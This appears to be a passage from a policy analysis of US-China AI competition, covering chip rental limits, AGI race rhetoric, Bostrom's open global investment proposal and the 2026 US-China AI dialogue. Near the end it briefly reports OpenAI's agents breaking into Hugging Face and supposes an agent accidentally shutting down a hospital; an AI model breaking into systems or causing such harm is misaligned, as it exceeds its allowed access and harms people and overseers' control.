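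The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes the figure of 750 to TechCrunch.

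DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score. Training it on 750 would have taken about five months instead of two, so even a strictly enforced limit would only have delayed V3. The limit would be a much greater obstacle to a 2026 frontier model, which needs far more computing.

These controls show that Washington wants to slow China down, but a government can do that without trying to reach AGI first. The policy has also been rather inconsistent for a government that believes the winner will take everything, because it tries to stay ahead while still earning money from the Chinese market. Washington has twice accepted a share of Nvidia's revenue from chips it had previously blocked. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November Trump suggested Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer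 the best.

The clearest official call for a race came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It wanted leading AI and cloud companies to get long-term government contracts. The following June, Bostrom (2025) noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government was publicly running a frontier AI project. Trump also compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI.

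DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made both governments pay more attention. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and in July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between Xi and leading business people in February, and officials announced the $138 billion fund less than three weeks later. But governments rarely design a 20-year fund in a few weeks, so DeepSeek probably influenced the fund's announcement more than its design.

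European governments have mostly tried to depend less on foreign suppliers. In February 2025 the European Commission set out to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from companies. The total included €20 billion for a few very large data centres. Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic firms, which is less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average week of the third quarter of 2026. The unit may help some British companies, but it isn't an attempt to build AGI first.

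### Whether both governments want AGI

China's published plans for AI are mainly about using it. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets of over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Factories, hospitals and local governments could make much progress towards these targets with existing models. China could also meet them if an American company built AGI first, so in this respect the two countries aren't necessarily pursuing the same goal.

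China's response to the H200 supports the same conclusion. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describing "a paucity of orders" for the chip while China develops its own. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would presumably let its companies buy every H200 they could get. Beijing seems to prefer independence from American suppliers, even if it means slower progress for several years. However, Bessent wants to show that American policy is working, and the licence conditions may also have deterred Chinese companies.

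There is some evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The state also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers openly pursue AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

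The Business Times reports that Liang told investors in 2026 he was pursuing AGI and cared more about advancing the technology than about making money. The government has not stopped him. His company, DeepSeek, had state attention, large Chinese investors and a plan to list in 2027. This weakens Hogarth's prediction that the party wouldn't allow a company to build AGI, but doesn't refute it. The party can easily tolerate his ambition while the result is a useful chatbot, and it could take control of DeepSeek if the company came close to building AGI.

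The American government doesn't have a single aim either. Its officials constantly say "super intelligence", but only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it. In the press release that announced the limits on renting chips, the government also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. Huawei's chip sales matter more to that goal than whether anyone in Beijing believes in AGI.

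Hogarth was right that China wouldn't overtake the American labs by 2026, but he may have expected chip controls to hold it back more than they have. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. At the usual pace, models gain about eight points on Epoch's index in seven months.

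Other estimates are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The first figure is a percentage and the others are in percentage points, so they may come from different tests. A small gap in test scores can also take a long time to close.

Liang seems less impressed by China's position. According to The Business Times, DeepSeek briefly suspended its fundraising after comments widely attributed to him about competition with the United States spread on social media. The comments reportedly described China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag. If he did make them, they are fairly credible, since a founder raising $12 billion has little reason to exaggerate his country's weaknesses.

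Following costs less than leading, as DeepSeek's V3 showed, which helps explain why the lag is so short despite the difference in spending. Chinese developers might find it much harder to pull ahead, because they would have to pay for experiments that they can now skip.

### Owning shares in several rivals

Some governments have avoided choosing a side among the American labs. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that was one of Stargate's first shareholders, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI and has a $5 billion infrastructure agreement with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

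Like the suppliers that back both OpenAI and Anthropic, these investors don't need any one lab to win, but their money makes it easier for every lab to spend more. They also have a political reason to invest, because Gulf states need American approval to import the best chips for their own data centres.

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, would like many more countries to own shares in the leading labs. He calls this open global investment. In his main example, an American AGI company sells shares to anyone in the world, including the governments of rival states. Any one country could own perhaps up to 20%. The American government regulates the company but promises not to seize it or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom thinks existing property law would protect foreign owners better than a new international body could, and that governments could start immediately.

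He also hopes that rivals who own part of the leading company will be less willing to take risks to beat it. *Racing to the Precipice* offers a way to estimate the effect. Suppose a follower's enmity is 0.5, with 0.3 from lost profits and 0.2 from fear of what the leader will do with its power. If the follower owns 20% of the leader's shares, it recovers a fifth of the lost profits, and its enmity falls to 0.44. When both sides know that the leader's advantage is 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 55%. The gain is modest because shares don't reduce the fear, which is probably the larger part of a government's enmity.

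Bostrom accepts that owning shares wouldn't be enough to persuade China to stop developing its own AI. A rival state that owned part of the company would still worry that Washington might refuse to sell it the best models. But he argues that a Manhattan Project or a privately held company would give rivals even stronger reasons to build their own. The comparison is convincing, but it means open investment would only slightly improve the present situation and wouldn't end a race.

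Foreign owners would also have to trust the host government. Bostrom proposes laws, treaties and repeated public pledges against seizure, and putting data centres in several countries so that the United States couldn't take all of them. But Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and the Chinese government would surely consider that before buying 20% of an American lab.

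His example also allows friendly governments to help the company get ahead by restricting its competitors' access to chips. China strongly objects to this policy, so the restrictions could increase its hostility by more than the shares reduced it.

Broad ownership doesn't necessarily give shareholders influence. Since November almost anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares, but the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Bostrom would like profits and votes to be widely spread, but he allows for special shares with up to 1,000 votes each, some for founders and some for citizens of countries that accept common rules.

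He argues that his model would still be fairer than a national project. He estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Both distributions are very unequal, and the comparison assumes that the United States would share nothing with other countries, but it supports his narrower point that government ownership isn't automatically more representative of the world.

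### Whether talk of a race causes one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous whether or not a race was under way. Such talk could persuade governments that only first place matters, discourage them from cooperating and make careful work on safety seem like a waste of time. It could also start a real race, because each government would respond to the other's speeches.

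An invented example shows when this can happen. Two governments each decide whether to race towards AGI. The table shows how one of them values the four possible results.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if neither races. But suppose one government thinks the other will race with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, while racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, so racing is better whenever p is above one third. A few aggressive speeches could raise p from 20% to 40% and start a race that neither government wanted.

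Now suppose that winning against a rival who holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and speeches don't change that. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued something like this in *Situational Awareness*, where he claimed that superintelligence would determine which country had military superiority and that the Chinese leadership would make an enormous effort once it understood this. Disagreement about race rhetoric is therefore largely about how much the first country to build AGI would gain, and nobody has good evidence about that.

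The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for people who want countries to race to superintelligence. American scientists began it largely because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up on a serious attempt by 1942. The Americans confirmed this only late in the war, and they finished the bomb anyway. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence was similarly thin.

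The United States and China are rivals in other ways. The United States limits chip sales, China threatens to retaliate, and both want military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Anyone who denied this rivalry to avoid race rhetoric would lose credibility. But a government can compete over chips, exports and weapons without believing that whoever builds AGI first will win everything, and China's behaviour so far fits this kind of competition better than a race to AGI.

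### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next talks were due by November. The two official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

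In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that for the warning channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the reports. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could count. Such a case is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

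The talks could help even if neither side slows down. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, doubted that relations would allow much more than the September agreement. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Harris and Vickers' models predict the most effort in this situation.

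On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced the new limits on renting chips. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. An obvious one was to let its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume, since the suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* points out.

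Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and didn't mention chips. At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries the same day, Trump rejected global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi might take this position because China is behind and slower progress at the frontier would give it time to catch up, but he might also take it because he worries about losing control of the technology.

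Bessent announced the most specific result a day after the meeting, saying both leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't start a major military operation without a human involved. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. However, VOA reports that the new agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
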